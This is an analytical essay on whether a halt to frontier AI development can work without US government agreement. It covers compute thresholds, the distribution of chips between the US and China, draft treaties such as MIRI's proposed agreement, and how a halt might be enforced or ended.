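# Does an international halt to frontier AI development need the agreement of the United States government?

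## What a halt would stop, and what it means for a government to agree

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the training runs that developers hope will surpass them. Most of the leading developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American companies. Since 2023 a number of researchers, campaigners and legislators have asked governments to stop frontier development, for a time or for good, chiefly because they fear that people will lose control of later systems. Their greatest worry is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. (Since September 2026 the Trump administration has also used "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, so the phrase in a White House document may refer to quite ordinary products.)

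Most of these proposals give the United States government a part, because the leading developers and much of the computing power are in the country. Whether a halt could happen without that government's agreement depends largely on chips, trade and diplomacy. It also depends on what "halt" and "agree" mean, since each can refer to several things.

### How developers make a frontier model

Developing a frontier model requires AI chips, processors that carry out many simple calculations in parallel and that only a few firms can make. A developer, or a cloud company that rents to it, installs tens of thousands of these chips in a data centre, with the power supply, cooling and fast cabling that let them work as one machine. During the training run, the chips pass a vast body of text, code and images through the model in batches. After each batch, they slightly adjust the model's weights, the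 billions of numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. Engineers call this long initial stage pre-training and the later refinement post-training. Researchers also test new designs and methods in smaller experiments, and what they learn makes the next run more productive.

Development could stop at any of these steps. A government could intervene at the chips by capping production, forbidding sales or requiring changes to the hardware. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose combining production quotas, export controls, a register that follows each chip to its owner, and chips that cannot take part in a run beyond a set size. They concede that the hardware changes in particular are not ready for use. Chips are easier to count than ideas or software because they are physical objects from a small number of factories. However,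 these controls would not stop the chips that developers already have from working.

Data centres are harder to hide, and a bill in Congress would already restrict them. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, would ban building or upgrading any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. The ban would also cover any site that draws more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or server racks supplied with 20 kilowatts or more. Existing sites could keep training models with the equipment they have, so the bill would limit growth without stopping current training runs.

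A developer can choose to delay a training run. Anthropic moved the pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and safeguards, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The delay was voluntary, so it does not show that a government could find a run that someone wanted to conceal. A rule on training runs also has to specify which training it covers. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of scientists, found that improvements come increasingly from post-training, as heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* notes. A ban on new pre-training alone would therefore leave developers free to keep improving the models they have.

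Research is the hardest step to stop, because it depends on people and code more than on large installations. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, considers an extreme case in which a government allows only heavily regulated companies to have a computer bigger than a laptop. Training methods get more efficient every year and laptops get faster, so eventually, perhaps after decades, a laptop would be enough to train an advanced system. A halt that leaves research alone would therefore work only for a limited time, though that might be a long time.

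### Halt, pause, slowdown and ban

A halt is a binding stop to AI development beyond a stated limit. Work below the limit continues, so under most proposals existing products stay on sale and small models remain legal. The campaign group PauseAI wants a worldwide halt to frontier development until developers know how to proceed safely and under democratic control (*Theory of Change*).

A pause is a halt with an intended end. The best-known request for one is the March 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories did not act quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium, which would have been binding, unlike the voluntary pause.

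Pauses differ most in what ends them, and this affects who has to agree. Astral Codex Ten distinguishes several kinds. A "simple" pause lasts a fixed number of months. A "surgical" pause begins just before systems become dangerous and lasts about as long as the leader's head start. If the nearest rival were two years behind, the leader could stop for slightly less than two years. In theory, a single leading company could do this without any government. A "regulatory" pause lasts until an agency and its rules are in place, so it needs at least one government. The data centre bill is roughly of this type, since construction could resume only after Congress had expressly ended the moratorium and passed laws that provide for, among other things, federal review of AI products before release. A total stop has no planned end and requires a way to deal with every country that could continue. For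 that, Astral Codex Ten suggests a "diplomatic miracle" or coercion.

A slowdown lowers the pace of development without stopping it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed one in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so, but he states that pacing does not mean halting model training (Amodei, 2026). Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first (Amodei, 2026). He still wants legislation that would govern the pace. An executive who calls for a slower frontier may therefore oppose a halt.

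A permanent ban on superintelligence forbids a kind of system and has no end date. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would bar any person or entity in the United States from developing or deploying such a system. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and other signatories of a public statement have asked for a similar prohibition, but one that would last only until there was broad scientific consensus that the work was safe and strong public support for it. Superintelligence does not yet exist, so under any ban of this sort a regulator would have to judge in advance whether a proposed system would qualify.

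### Training compute and the number in the law

Partly to avoid that judgement, most drafters of limits use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, while FLOPS, with a capital S, means floating-point operations per second. Al Ramiah and colleagues report that regulatory proposals often cite 10^20 FLOPS as a limit for a cluster of chips and 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling for a training run. A cluster running at 10^20 FLOPS would reach 10^25 FLOP in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

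Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the size of training runs, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Under a limit of 10^25, OpenAI would have had to stop about halfway through. In 2025, the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations, ten times that limit, according to the International AI Safety Report as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

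Legislators have not agreed on how much training computation makes an AI system advanced. The House version of the superintelligence ban generally sets the minimum at 10^25 operations, The Standard reports, while the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill on testing advanced systems, sets it at 10^26. A halt at 10^26 would let developers keep making models about the size of the largest in 2025, while a halt at 10^25 would limit them to smaller models than some they have already sold.

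Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer it to direct tests of a model's abilities because such tests can miss unforeseen kinds of failure, and because a government can enforce a compute limit before the model exists. But better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so any fixed limit goes out of date. They suggest an expert panel that can revise the limit quickly, using broad tests of ability as a guide. If a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than its predecessors, the panel can adjust the threshold. A government that agreed to such a halt would be agreeing to a limit that can change, and would want to know who has the power to change it.

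### National and international halts

A national halt binds the companies, people and data centres under one state's authority. An international halt restrains developers in several states, usually through an agreement between their governments. The two can overlap, because a national law can have effects abroad. The data centre bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or deploying models at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Even without a treaty, the bill would put pressure on every country that buys such hardware from the United States.

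A halt in only one country would let development continue abroad. In an essay summarised by Astral Codex Ten, Nora Belrose, a critic of pausing, expected developers in a pausing country to train models secretly on machines rented abroad, and the least cautious researchers to take remote jobs with foreign laboratories. She also expected other governments to encourage investment and try to get ahead. PauseAI has a similar worry about competition but campaigns for an international pause, because it thinks a local one is unlikely when companies and countries both want to be first.

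Some heads of AI companies have also made their support for a slowdown conditional on other countries taking part. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. In February, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries also did. Both statements appear in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. A halt in the United States alone would not meet either condition.

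Middle powers, such as Japan, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, are states other than the United States and China with enough wealth, technology or diplomatic weight to affect AI policy. A non-party is a state that has not joined an agreement and is not bound by it. People who discuss non-parties to an AI agreement usually have China or some smaller rival in mind. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, has the United States and China as its leading parties. But if middle powers made an agreement by themselves, the United States could be a non-party, and by far the most important one.

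### Four meanings of agreement

In the most demanding sense, the US government agrees to a halt when the United States ratifies a treaty. The president's negotiators settle the text, two-thirds of the senators present must consent (67 if all 100 vote), and the president then ratifies the treaty. It binds the country under international law, including under later presidents, unless the United States withdraws.

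The government can also adopt a policy without a treaty. Congress might pass a law, the president might issue an order, or the United States and China might announce matching limits without signing a treaty. The effect on an American data centre could be the same as under a treaty, but the United States would have no legal obligation to other countries, and a president can easily withdraw a predecessor's order.

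Toleration is a much weaker form of agreement. The government does not restrain its own developers or join the halt, but it lets other states act without punishing them through, for instance, tariffs or threats to withdraw military protection.

Compliance under pressure differs from all of these in motive. The government limits its developers because others have made the consequences of continuing too severe, and it would stop if the pressure ended. Such compliance is therefore likely to be less stable than a freely chosen policy, though the two may look identical from outside.

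Whether a halt needs American agreement depends on what counts as agreement. Suppose that several middle powers control a machine that every maker of advanced chips needs, and that they stop supplying it. American companies keep the chips they own but cannot build the clusters for their next models, so development of larger models ends. The United States has signed no treaty and passed no law, so if agreement means ratification or policy, the halt did not need it. But if the president could have made the suppliers give way by threatening tariffs and chose not to, the halt did need American agreement, in the sense of toleration. If instead the president had imposed the tariffs, failed to move the suppliers and then accepted a limit on training in return for new machines, the halt would have rested on American compliance under pressure.

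The claim that a halt needs Washington's agreement is easiest to refute if "agree" means ratify and hardest if it means tolerate. A treaty that enters into force without an American signature does little to refute the claim if the United States can still wreck it. PauseAI's proposal for a "unilateral supply-chain pause" goes furthest toward removing the need for American consent. The group argues that the chip industry depends so heavily on three companies that a pause by any one of them would pause the whole AI industry. If that is right, American consent matters only to the extent that the government can prevent or undo the pause. However, the *Theory of Change* does not estimate how long developers could continue with the chips they already have.

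The president, Congress, the federal agencies and the courts each hold part of the power to agree, and in 2026 they have not been united on AI oversight. President Trump has resisted calls for more of it, while the bill to ban superintelligence was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree even on milder rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release. The administration has instead set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending bills on AI oversight, according to the same article.

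Each kind of agreement involves a different mix of these actors. A treaty requires the president and a large majority of the Senate. A statute requires both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. Agencies then have to carry out the statute. The data centre bill, for example, would give the Secretary of Energy powers of subpoena and inspection and leave the export ban to the Secretary of Commerce. Judges could suspend or strike down a law, and could do so more easily to an executive order that no statute supports. Toleration depends mostly on the president, who directs trade and foreign policy from day to day. The claim that Washington will never agree to a halt may therefore be true of one president and one kind of agreement but wrong about others.

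## The argument that Washington must agree first

The view that a halt needs the United States government rests on four premises:

1. A halt fails unless it binds every project able to reach the frontier.
2. Most such projects are under US jurisdiction.
3. Other states cannot stop these projects against Washington's will at a cost that they would bear.
4. Nobody inside the United States can stop them without the federal government.

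If all four premises are true, a halt cannot work unless the US government agrees first. Premise 2 is stronger than necessary, though. If a halt has to bind every capable project, Washington's agreement is required even if only one of those projects is American, provided that only Washington can stop it. The word "most" in premise 2 matters only if a halt can succeed while missing some projects.

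By the same reasoning, a halt would also need the agreement of every other government with a capable project, such as China's, unless someone could force that government to comply. Premises 1 and 2 therefore do not single out Washington. The United States stands out because it would be unusually hard to coerce (premise 3) and because so much development would continue if it stayed outside the halt.

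### Who holds the view

The MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) come closest to stating the whole argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They write that an effective halt "must extend to all countries", and they call the United States and China "essential stakeholders" because they are the leading powers and most frontier development takes place there. They expect a coalition that includes both to attract nearly all other states and to suppress development in the rest.

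In its October 2024 proposal, PauseAI (2024) called for a global pause and also asked the United States in particular to pause at once, because the country is "home to virtually all leading AI companies".

David Krueger, who gave the keynote speech at a round of protests for an AI pause, concentrates on America because "China has shown more interest in slowing down and regulating", according to *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten. This judgement about which government is harder to persuade could be right even if the two countries had equal numbers of chips. In Krueger's plan, company leaders agree to a conditional pause first, followed by the United States and China, and then the rest of the world.

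In Krueger's plan, each government's promise takes effect only when the others make theirs, so neither Washington nor Beijing has to stop before the other. The argument from the four premises implies that American agreement is necessary, but Washington could be the last to agree. MIRI's *The Coalition* considers it plausible that one of the two governments will be fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other has only enough doubt to hesitate. If so, the confident government could be Beijing rather than Washington.

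### Whether a halt must cover every capable project

Economists have a theory of when a common effort can survive without some of its members. A public good is one that people can enjoy without leaving less for others, and from which nobody can exclude them. Countries tend to undersupply such goods because each can enjoy what the others pay for. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international cooperation, distinguishes three ways in which national efforts combine, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). If qᵢ is the effort of country i, and Q is the amount of the good that the world receives, they are:

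- **Weakest link:** Q = min(qᵢ). The country that does least determines the result. A disease that survives in one country is not extinct.
- **Best shot:** Q = max(qᵢ). One country's effort is enough. American researchers developed the polio vaccines, and the whole world uses them.
- **Summation:** Q = Σqᵢ. Only the total matters, as with cuts in greenhouse gases.

In his later book *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett adds the category of mutual restraint, where the good consists in countries not doing something. His table, reproduced by the research group AI Impacts (2016), lists the non-use of nuclear weapons and bans on nuclear testing and biotechnology research as examples. Countries must agree on what they will not do, and enforcement is difficult, but they need not share any costs. AI Impacts applied the scheme to superintelligence. It classed refraining from a race as mutual restraint, and the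 technical work of making such a system safe as a best-shot good, which one country might well supply alone.

A halt is plainly a case of mutual restraint, which describes what each state has to do. How much the others lose if one state refuses depends on what the halt is meant to prevent. If the danger is that a single superintelligent system anywhere could kill everyone, then development is a best-shot activity, because the most advanced project determines when the danger arrives and the efforts of the others hardly matter. Preventing it is then a weakest-link good, and premise 1 is true.

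If the aim is more modest, such as fewer accidents or slower job losses, the total amount of development may matter more. A halt that missed a few projects would still bring most of the benefit. Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, makes a similar point about climate change, noting that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to affect the result. On this view premise 1 is false, but Washington remains important because a halt without the largest developer would lose most of its effect. Most advocates of a halt fear superintelligence, so their argument requires the weakest-link version.

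Even then, "every country" means every country that could reach the frontier, and a halt would make that group larger. A latecomer would no longer have to catch up with a moving leader and would need only enough chips for one training run at the legal limit. A halt that bound every capable project on its first day might therefore miss a new one a year later. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a state outside an agreement that was far behind but acquires these chips and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier facility so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt site would take twelve. Finke therefore recommends that parties be able to withdraw at four months' notice.

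#### The incentive to stay outside

The eradication of smallpox suggests that countries can provide weakest-link goods. Once every other country had eliminated the disease, the last one had a strong reason to do the same, because it could then stop vaccinating. Barrett calls this a coordination game, in which each country wants to do its part provided that the others do theirs. If the last country would rather not act even when the others have, the game is a prisoners' dilemma, and the others have to enforce the agreement.

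Whether a halt resembles a prisoners' dilemma depends on what governments believe about AI. It does if they expect advanced AI to bring great wealth and military power. Each government then gains most by continuing while everyone else stops, and the temptation to continue grows with each rival that stops. But a government that expects superintelligence to kill its own people has no reason to build it, whatever other countries do.

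*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies on the second belief. It concedes that a leader who saw a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of extinction might take the gamble, but argues that the evidence points to near-certain death. Governments would have to accept that claim, which many experts dispute. Scher and colleagues themselves report that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent, which is much closer to the 5 percent in the gamble than to certain death.

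The website's second answer is that if the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all regarded an attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their survival, they could deter a remaining holdout or, in the end, use military force. It cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. So a halt has to bind every capable project, but not every government has to consent. This works well against a small state but is much less plausible against the United States, which carried out that strike. If the United States were the holdout, the coalition would lose its strongest member and face its strongest opponent.

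#### The objection that development would move

Critics of a pause have long argued that stopping in some countries would move the work to less careful ones. Nora Belrose, for example, warned of secret training abroad and researchers who leave. Barrett describes a similar effect in pollution control, called trade leakage. Countries that cut their pollution are in effect penalised, because their industries' costs rise and production shifts to countries without pollution rules, where emissions then increase.

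Chips could also move to developers outside the halt. American sites have taken most of the world's supply, and if they stopped buying, manufacturers would have a strong reason to sell more elsewhere, perhaps at lower prices. The halting country could forbid the exports, as the Sanders data centre bill would, but stopping people from emigrating would be harder.

Another part of the objection is that a leader that pauses early and alone may use up its lead when it has less to gain from doing so, and face a closer race later.

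Supporters of a halt mostly accept all this. In the Astral Codex Ten dialogue, the supporter repeatedly tries to explain that she wants a mutual pause, while her opponent keeps attacking a unilateral one. PauseAI's 2024 request that individual countries start "right now" is a partial exception. The objection is a reason to believe premise 1, but it does not count against a halt that covers every capable country. It supports premise 1 more strongly if the countries outside the halt are both able to continue and less careful than those that stopped. Their ability to continue depends partly on chips.

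### Where the computing power and the developers are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, as of October 2026, that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips that China makes itself, leaving about 18 percent for all other countries. An earlier Epoch AI count of large chip clusters, as of May 2025, put the American share at about three-quarters and the Chinese share at 15 percent. The American share is similar in both estimates, but their methods differ, so the lower Chinese figure in the later one does not prove a decline.

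Ownership of AI compute is about as concentrated as its location. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI could therefore lose access to computing power through a rule that applied only to the companies that own those chips. Some of the 71 percent is probably in data centres abroad, where the building is under another government's authority even though the American government has authority over the owner.

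The gap in capacity between the largest American and Chinese sites is even wider. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is the biggest AI data centre in the world, and Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of its capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Chinese site at about 81,000 H100-equivalents (a unit based on the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip), which implies a little under 1.2 million for Colossus 2. The world had around 20 million in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

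China may have somewhat more AI compute than official trade would account for, but no plausible correction would bring it near the American total. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all Chinese AI compute. The estimate leaves out chips in other countries that Chinese customers rent through the cloud, which American export rules generally permit.

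Training is similarly concentrated. On Dror Poleg's data dashboard, which draws on Epoch AI's database of notable models, the United States and China account for nearly all estimated frontier training compute as of August 2026. Premise 2 is therefore true by any of these measures, even though not every capable project is American.

#### How little a capable project needs

A country's share of the world's chips is a poor guide to whether it can reach the frontier, because a single training run uses only a small part of them. The Horinger site has 0.4 percent of the world's AI compute, or 81,000 H100-equivalents. If an H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second and a training run achieves 40 percent of this in practice, Horinger would perform about 3.2 × 10^19 useful operations per second and reach 10^26 operations in about 36 days. The largest runs of 2025 probably passed that level,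 but even a run five times as large would take Horinger only about six months. This assumes that Huawei's chips work together as well as Nvidia's, which may be generous.

Training a good model can also take much less compute than training the largest ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train DeepSeek-R1, and that OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B. They describe models of this size as near the frontier in 2025, although each took about a fifth to a quarter of GPT-4's training compute. Both are open-weight models, meaning that their developers have published the weights for anyone to download. A halt could stop developers from training successors, but nobody could recall the copies already downloaded. A state outside the halt could build on these weights.

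American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Finke, who cites a 2026 estimate by Emberson. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They put the next country after China perhaps a couple of years behind. These lags are rough, and comparisons of released models would miss anything a laboratory keeps to itself. But seven months is a small lead given that the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China.

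### Two halts with one side missing

#### The United States halts alone

Suppose that every American developer stops on the same day and nobody else does. The Chinese frontier is then seven months behind the American one, measured at the pace of American progress before the halt. If Chinese developers continue at the same pace as before, they reach the point where the Americans stopped after seven months. From then on the world's frontier advances at the old rate, seven months behind where it would have been.

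But the pace might change. Let s be the new Chinese pace, with s = 1 for the old one. Chinese developers now draw level after 7/s months. Once they have done so, the delay to the world's frontier T months after the start of the halt is

delay = 7 + (1 − s)T months.

If the United States halted alone, developers elsewhere would have to close a seven-month gap before they could advance the frontier. At half the pace the frontier was moving before the halt, they would catch up in 14 months, and after two years the frontier would be 19 months behind where it would have been without the halt. At one and a half times that pace, they would catch up in less than five months, and the delay would be gone after 14 months. From then on, the American halt would have made matters worse, because the frontier would be more advanced than if the United States had kept going.

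Chinese AI development would probably slow if the United States halted its own, because Chinese developers could no longer learn from new American models. If Washington also closed the routes for smuggled and rented chips, they would depend more on Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it has no access to foreign memory chips. Epoch AI separately calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

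These comparisons overstate how hard it would be for China to catch up, because a halted American industry would no longer be using Nvidia's new chips and the level China had to reach would stay fixed. If the halt left exports open, China could also buy many of those chips. Export policy could therefore affect the length of the delay more than the seven-month lead does. With tight controls, a lone American halt might gain a year or more, but China would still end up ahead unless it also stopped.

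#### Everyone except the United States halts

If China and every other country stopped completely while American developers carried on, frontier development would not be delayed at first, because the most advanced models are already American. After a year, the United States would be 19 months ahead of China instead of seven.

The halt could still affect American companies indirectly. They might lose the use of data centres abroad, and they could no longer cite Chinese competition as a reason to hurry. With a lead of 19 months, they could also pause for longer themselves. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be competing with one another, and the foreign halt would not oblige them to use the extra time for safety.

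The example assumes that foreign suppliers keep selling chips to American companies. This is a large assumption because, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. If the halting countries also withheld chips, they would be trying to stop American development from outside, which they cannot do according to premise 3.

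| Who halts | Who leads afterwards | Delay to the world's frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone except the United States | American developers | None at first |
| The United States alone | Chinese developers | About seven months at an unchanged Chinese pace |
| The United States and China, without global enforcement | The next-closest country | Probably a couple of years, according to Scher and colleagues |
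| Every country able to reach the frontier | Nobody | As long as the halt lasts |

#### Necessary and sufficient

Stopping American development is necessary for a halt, because the frontier would not slow if only other countries stopped. It is not sufficient, because Chinese developers would eventually pass the point where the Americans had stopped. People who say that a pause is useless because China would continue may well be right that an American halt is not sufficient, but this does not show that a halt could succeed without the United States.

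The best reason for treating Washington as special is that a halt of any length needs the United States, while it needs China only if it outlasts the American lead. For a pause of less than about seven months, the "surgical" pause, American developers are enough, because nobody else could overtake them before it ended. Premise 1 is therefore false for that pause. For anything longer, China also has to stop, or at least slow down a great deal. A halt of many years, which Scher and colleagues think may be required, also needs countries that have no frontier developer today.

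So far the argument concerns only American *developers*. They could stop because the federal government ordered them to, because another country forced them to, or because someone else in the United States persuaded or compelled them. Premises 3 and 4 are supposed to rule out the last two, and each needs its own evidence.

### What would refute the other two premises

Premise 3 is that other states cannot stop American projects by any means they would be willing to use. Barrett's theory of enforcement suggests that a counterexample would need a threat that is both severe and credible. It must be severe enough that the United States would rather cooperate than be punished, and credible in that the states making it would be better off carrying it out than backing down. When a state breaks a treaty on mutual restraint, the usual punishment is for the others to resume what they had given up.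 Against the United States, this threat would not be severe, because its rivals would start from behind. It would also not be credible, because rivals who believed that superintelligence was deadly would endanger themselves by resuming development.

Other states would therefore need a different kind of threat. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. To refute premise 3, somebody would have to show that a group of states could deny American developers something essential, or impose a comparable loss, before those developers finished the systems in question. They would also have to show how long American companies could continue with the chips they already have, and that the group would hold together when Washington retaliated, for example with tariffs.

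Premise 4 would be false if companies, individual states or local authorities could stop frontier development while the federal government did nothing. An agreement among all the leading developers would be evidence that companies could do this, if it held after one of them saw a chance to get ahead. A short delay by a single company is much weaker evidence. A law in a state such as California would be evidence that states could do it, if the law stopped training by companies based there, survived in court and did not just move the work to Texas or Tennessee. In either case, Congress and the president would also have to leave the restraint in place. If they could overturn it but chose not to, premise 4 would be false only if tolerating the restraint does not count as agreeing to it.

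## An agreement led by the United States and China

A halt that outlasts the American lead needs both the United States and China, so the most direct route is an agreement between the two governments. Scher and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the fullest draft of such an agreement in November 2025. They offer it as an example and expect negotiators to split its contents among several agreements, as they did with nuclear weapons. The draft sets out in some detail what the United States would be agreeing to.

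### What the draft would limit

The draft would set a low ceiling on training, banning every run above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 by Epoch AI's estimate. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval in advance, and smaller runs would not. Further training of older models would be capped at 10^23, so developers could not get round the ban by adding to them. The 50 to 100 models that had passed 10^24 by the middle of 2025 could stay in use, partly because the weights of many are public.

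Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ceiling below the current frontier. Training methods would keep improving until the agreement took effect, so by then 10^24 operations would produce a more capable model than in 2025. They compare this to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits on warships required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large vessels.

A developer wanting to train a model between the two limits would first submit the code, the data and an estimate of the operations. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. An American company training a fairly small model in the United States would therefore need a Chinese inspector's signature. The technical body that administers the agreement could exempt uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

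To enforce the limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Each member state would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, place it in a declared facility and enter its location and contents in a register. The state would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The threshold also fits the training limits, because 16 H100s running efficiently need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Companies would still own their data centres and could keep running existing models in them. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

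The most contentious part of the draft is its restriction on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need permission. The draft would therefore restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered chips, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

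To enforce this, each country would set up an agency with power to impose penalties. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so the task is conceivable. American courts might still block it. American law already treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone outside government, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech. A 1979 case about an article on the hydrogen bomb might have led to such a ruling, but the government dropped the case.

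### Who would be in charge, and who would be outside

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, which could admit others. Any new decision would need consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The head of that body could change a limit immediately if delay was dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

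So the United States would keep a veto over changes after it joined. This should make it easier for Washington to accept the agreement. But the Council also approves challenge inspections, which are visits to sites where somebody suspects a violation. If the consensus rule applies to these as well, either government could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft compensates by leaving both countries free to use their own satellites and intelligence services.

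Scher and colleagues regard only the United States and China as indispensable, and leave membership of the Council open to negotiation. Taiwan's diplomatic status would complicate membership for the island, which is home to the chipmaker TSMC. Taiwan has not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it accepts international inspections under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement for chips would also depend on the United States.

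Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement, and would need permission to sell them other advanced chips. Those countries could still rent monitored chips inside a member state, unless the coalition forbade that too. Access to chips is thus the main reward for joining. Members would also have to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop superintelligence projects in non-member countries. This is stricter than the NPT, which India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and which did not stop them from building nuclear weapons.

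If a member broke the rules, the others would first go through a dispute settlement process and could then take what the draft calls protective actions, from sanctions to disrupting the project. Anyone who trained a model beyond the limits without authorisation would be presumed to be seeking superintelligence, so the other members would not have to prove intent. Declared facilities would be easier to disable than scattered ones.

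Withdrawal is a bigger problem, because a departing member would keep its chips and working data centres. To limit the damage, the draft would require both Council members to approve transfers of chip-making equipment, taking into account whether the recipient might leave. The Council could also cap the number of new chips each year. Scher and colleagues concede that if governments dismantled the chips and factories instead, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI.

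### A lighter treaty, and how a halt would end

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed in 2025, would require less of governments at the start. Developers could continue work above a compute threshold under close supervision, with audits of their models, information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable. A government that doubts the danger could therefore sign the treaty without having to halt development immediately.

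Scher and colleagues argue against waiting for such a warning. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and once a dangerous model exists, a ban on training is no longer enough. Governments would then also have to control how people use the chips that run it, which is harder and more intrusive. The conditional treaty seems easier to sign, but it would work only if the institutes recognised the danger in time and governments obeyed them just when the newest model looked most valuable.

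Both treaties also need rules for ending a pause. Finke studies this problem, assuming that China and the members of NATO have agreed to a ceiling on training compute. Finke examined several weapons and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly provide for withdrawal by a single state.

According to Finke, a good condition for raising the ceiling should above all reflect the real level of risk. It should also, in order of importance, preserve the freedom of the states involved, be easy to verify and have a precedent. These aims conflict. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it does not reflect the risk, and developers who expected the agreement to lapse would spend the last months preparing to start again. A council of experts could judge the risk better, but governments might not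 accept its verdict, especially if they cared more about unemployment or less about extinction than the experts did.

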